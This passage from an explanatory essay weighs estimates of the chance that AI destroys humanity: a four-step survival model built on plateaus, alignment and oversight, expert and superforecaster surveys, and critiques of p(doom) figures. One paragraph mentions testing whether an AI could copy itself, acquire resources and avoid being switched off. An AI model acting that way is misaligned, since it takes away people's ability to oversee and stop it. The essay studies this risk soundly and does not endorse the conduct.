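They compare the future to a series of up to four tosses of differently weighted coins. Heads on any toss saves humanity, and only four tails in a row destroy it. The probability of destruction is therefore the chance that the technical plateau fails, times the chance that the cultural plateau fails given that, and so on. They work through several imaginary people's estimates:

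| Chance that this saves humanity if everything above it fails | Strong optimist | Moderate optimist | Believer in alignment | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 90% | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Cultural plateau | 90% | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Alignment | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Oversight | 90% | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| Humanity is destroyed | 0.01% | 6.25% | 21.6% | 65.6% |

The optimist's and pessimist's estimates differ by a factor of nine on each line and by a factor of more than 6,000 in the result. Cappelen and colleagues think the strong optimist's confidence is unreasonable, and that the chance of destruction is at least 5%. If you think there is an 80% chance that at least one of the plateaus will happen, you need to be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight will work to keep the chance of destruction below 5%.

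That is a fair demand, though 75% is not extreme confidence, and someone who was 90% sure of a plateau and 90% sure of the rest would get a 1% chance of destruction. The figures also cover a few thousand years, so they can't be compared directly with Carlsmith's estimate for 2070. Destruction here means extinction, near-extinction or people losing the ability to make meaningful choices. A world in which AI systems held political power but left people considerable freedom in their private lives would count as survival.

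The method's main merit is that sceptics have to state what they are relying on. Cal Newport relies on a technical plateau, at least for now. Gary Marcus doubts that even a hostile superintelligence could kill everyone. That also counts as a technical plateau, which the philosophers define as AI never becoming powerful enough to destroy humanity. Yet someone estimating the probability of a plateau would probably think about computer chips and training data, and forget how hard it would be to reach the last few thousand people.

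The philosopher Leonard Dung makes this objection in general terms. A list of survival stories can formally cover every possibility and still leave out futures that nobody considered when choosing the numbers. His example is a world with many superhuman AI systems, some of them misaligned, in which none can take over because the others would stop it. Because missing survival stories make the risk look too high and missing stories of destruction make it look too low, Dung suggests using survival stories for an upper bound and arguments like Carlsmith's for a lower one. Someone whose lower bound is above their upper bound has made a mistake. But these are true bounds only if the individual figures are right. Somebody who overestimates the probability of each of Carlsmith's steps will get a "lower bound" that is far too high.

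Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound, but doubt that it is far too high. If you list the obvious reasons why a friend might miss your party, they say, it would be odd if the friend stayed away for a reason that wasn't on the list. This comparison makes their case look stronger than it is, because we have seen many people miss parties and have no such experience with superintelligent AI. They are willing to add Dung's world of many AI systems as a fifth story, and give a simple model of it. Suppose 30% of superintelligent systems turn out aligned. With only one system, humanity has a 30% chance of surviving. If there are many systems and they bargain with each other, the aligned ones might secure about 30% of the world's resources, and humanity survives. But the systems might fight instead, or the aligned ones might be weaker because making them safe had reduced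 their abilities.

Two other replies each concern a single line of the table. Rory Svarc defended alignment by pointing out that states often have conflicting goals without destroying one another. Cappelen and colleagues answer that states deter each other because they are similarly powerful, which might not be true of people and a superintelligence. Aksel Sterri and Peder Skjelbred suggested that mass unemployment could lead to a ban on further AI research. Cappelen and colleagues doubt it, because the Luddites failed to stop the textile machines and discontented American workers have little influence on Chinese policy. The one lasting success they know of is a New Jersey law that still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol.

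Kate Vredenburgh of the London School of Economics objects to the order of the tosses. In the model, a technical plateau ends the danger, but moderately capable systems might be enough to cause a slow weakening of society like the one Kasirzadeh describes, in which case a plateau would not end the danger. Cappelen and colleagues reply that systems able to cause extinction over centuries are powerful by their definition, so such a case would not be a plateau. This reply keeps the model consistent but makes the top line much harder to estimate, because it now depends on how fragile societies are as well as on what AI can do. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, adds that any estimate of this kind leaves out two kinds of uncertainty, about what our choices would lead to and about whether we have listed all possible states of the world.

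### What groups of people say

Other researchers have simply asked people for a number. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes a tournament, held from June to October 2022, in which 89 superforecasters and 80 experts made forecasts and tried to persuade each other. In April and May 2023 the institute ran a smaller study of why people disagree, with 11 worried experts and 11 sceptics, most of whom were superforecasters. In autumn 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences and journals. More recently, MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland surveyed 272 experts, and Scribner charted some of the results in September 2026.

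| Who answered | What they estimated | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2022 | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | The same | 3% |
| Sceptics, 2023 | AI causes extinction or an unrecoverable collapse by 2100 | 0.12% |
| Worried experts, 2023 | The same | 20% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", with no date | 5% |
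| Experts in the MIT and Queensland survey | Dangerous AI capabilities cause catastrophic harm between 2025 and 2030 | 21.5% |

The bottom figure is by far the highest for such a short period, but catastrophic harm is a much lower threshold than extinction. The same experts gave cyberattacks and weapons 21%, and false information 12.8%. None of these figures is an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone by 2030.

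The way a question is asked can change the estimates even when the threshold stays the same. Grace and colleagues asked another group of their researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. This is only one of the ways it could happen, so the median should have been lower than 5%, but it was 10%. When the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 1,000, gave risks of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute thought the effect would be smaller for experts, because most had already considered the question, and for superforecasters, because they are used to probabilities. One reader pointed out that even a thousandth of that effect would change estimates by a factor of a thousand.

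The samples are unusual as well. About 42% of the tournament's experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, in which many people worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. More than half of the experts dropped out. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and they have done less well on AI. An AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, but the median forecast in the tournament was 2035 among superforecasters and 2030 among experts. This is a reason to distrust low estimates for the early steps in a route, but it is much weaker evidence about whether people would fail to regain control, where the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith.

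Few people changed their minds in the tournament, and the 2023 study provided more evidence on why. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it and the worried experts 31, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Yet the sceptics' estimate of the risk only rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups then looked for questions that could be answered before 2030 and would bring their estimates closer. One of the best was whether testers would show that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being switched off. The groups expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap.

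The two groups disagreed more deeply about how the world usually works. The sceptics started from the observation that big changes are slow, while the worried experts started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of humans on most continents. They also disagreed about whether killing everyone would still be hard for a very advanced AI, and about how well society would respond. But their forecasts for the next thousand years were close. The sceptics put the chance that AI would cause extinction, halve the population or make people's lives miserable at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. Much of the dispute is therefore about how soon AI could cause a disaster and whether that disaster would kill everyone.

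### Are the numbers good enough to use?

Geoffrey Hinton puts the probability of doom at 10–20%, but told CNN in August 2026 that anybody who gives such a figure is "really just making a wild guess". Scribner collects other estimates, ranging from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to AMI Labs founder Yann LeCun's view that doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% within a decade is the same kind of estimate.

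Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in a 2024 essay that these estimates are too unreliable to guide policy. A probability can come from past frequencies, as a car insurer's does, or from a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's estimate for an asteroid does. Neither exists for AI catastrophe, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. They can earn trust by forecasting well, but a good record on elections is little evidence that someone can judge the probability of very rare events. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to events whose true probability is 0.01%, about 300 of them would have to fail to happen before anybody could be fairly sure that 1% was too high (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%). Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that help across a wide range of estimates, and to reject severe restrictions on AI that only a high estimate could justify.

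Andrew Lohn, of the research centre CSET, thinks asking for a probability is often the wrong question. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, Lohn (2026) imagines a die with a star on one side, two blank sides and three that you haven't seen. One of the six sides certainly has a star, so your "Belief" in a star is 1/6. Up to four sides could have one, so its "Plausibility" is 4/6. If you go only by the sides you have seen, its probability is 1/3. A single figure doesn't show how much of the die is unknown. Similarly, an expert who says 25% might have strong evidence that catastrophe is unlikely but possible, or almost no evidence, three quarters of it against catastrophe. A government would want to know which, because in the second case it could learn a lot by funding research.

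Breaking a forecast into steps can be useful even when the overall probability isn't. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that tracing pathways and estimating their likelihood can reduce uncertainty about AI, and Carlsmith's table showed where he and the superforecasters disagreed. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) is more doubtful about current work. Experts dispute the structure of the scenarios as well as the numbers, and existing studies mostly express this uncertainty by describing several scenarios, which gives a government little help in setting a threshold or choosing between safeguards.

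Governments still have to choose, and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares them to NASA before the launch of *Challenger*. The engineers who warned against launching had no large trials to draw on, but NASA still had to decide whether to launch or wait. The paper argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before people should take precautions. One objection is that anyone could then demand anything by threatening a large enough disaster. The paper answers that the probabilities people claim for AI are far from tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that those probabilities are what is in dispute. But even a 0.1% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8 million deaths on average, and governments spend heavily to prevent far fewer.

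Vredenburgh points out that a rule of precaution can give opposite answers depending on whether it is applied to AI systems one at a time or all together. If each new system adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, its benefits will usually seem worth the risk. But a thousand such systems together carry a risk of about 9.5% (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰), and nobody ever decided to accept that total.

The exact figure hardly matters for some decisions. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of most people dying warranted the same response as a 25% chance, since both were far too high. Preparing hospitals and power companies to work through an emergency shutdown of AI would be worthwhile at either figure. But a worldwide halt to AI development would delay new medicines and much else, so a government considering one would have good reason to care whether the risk was 0.1% or 20%.
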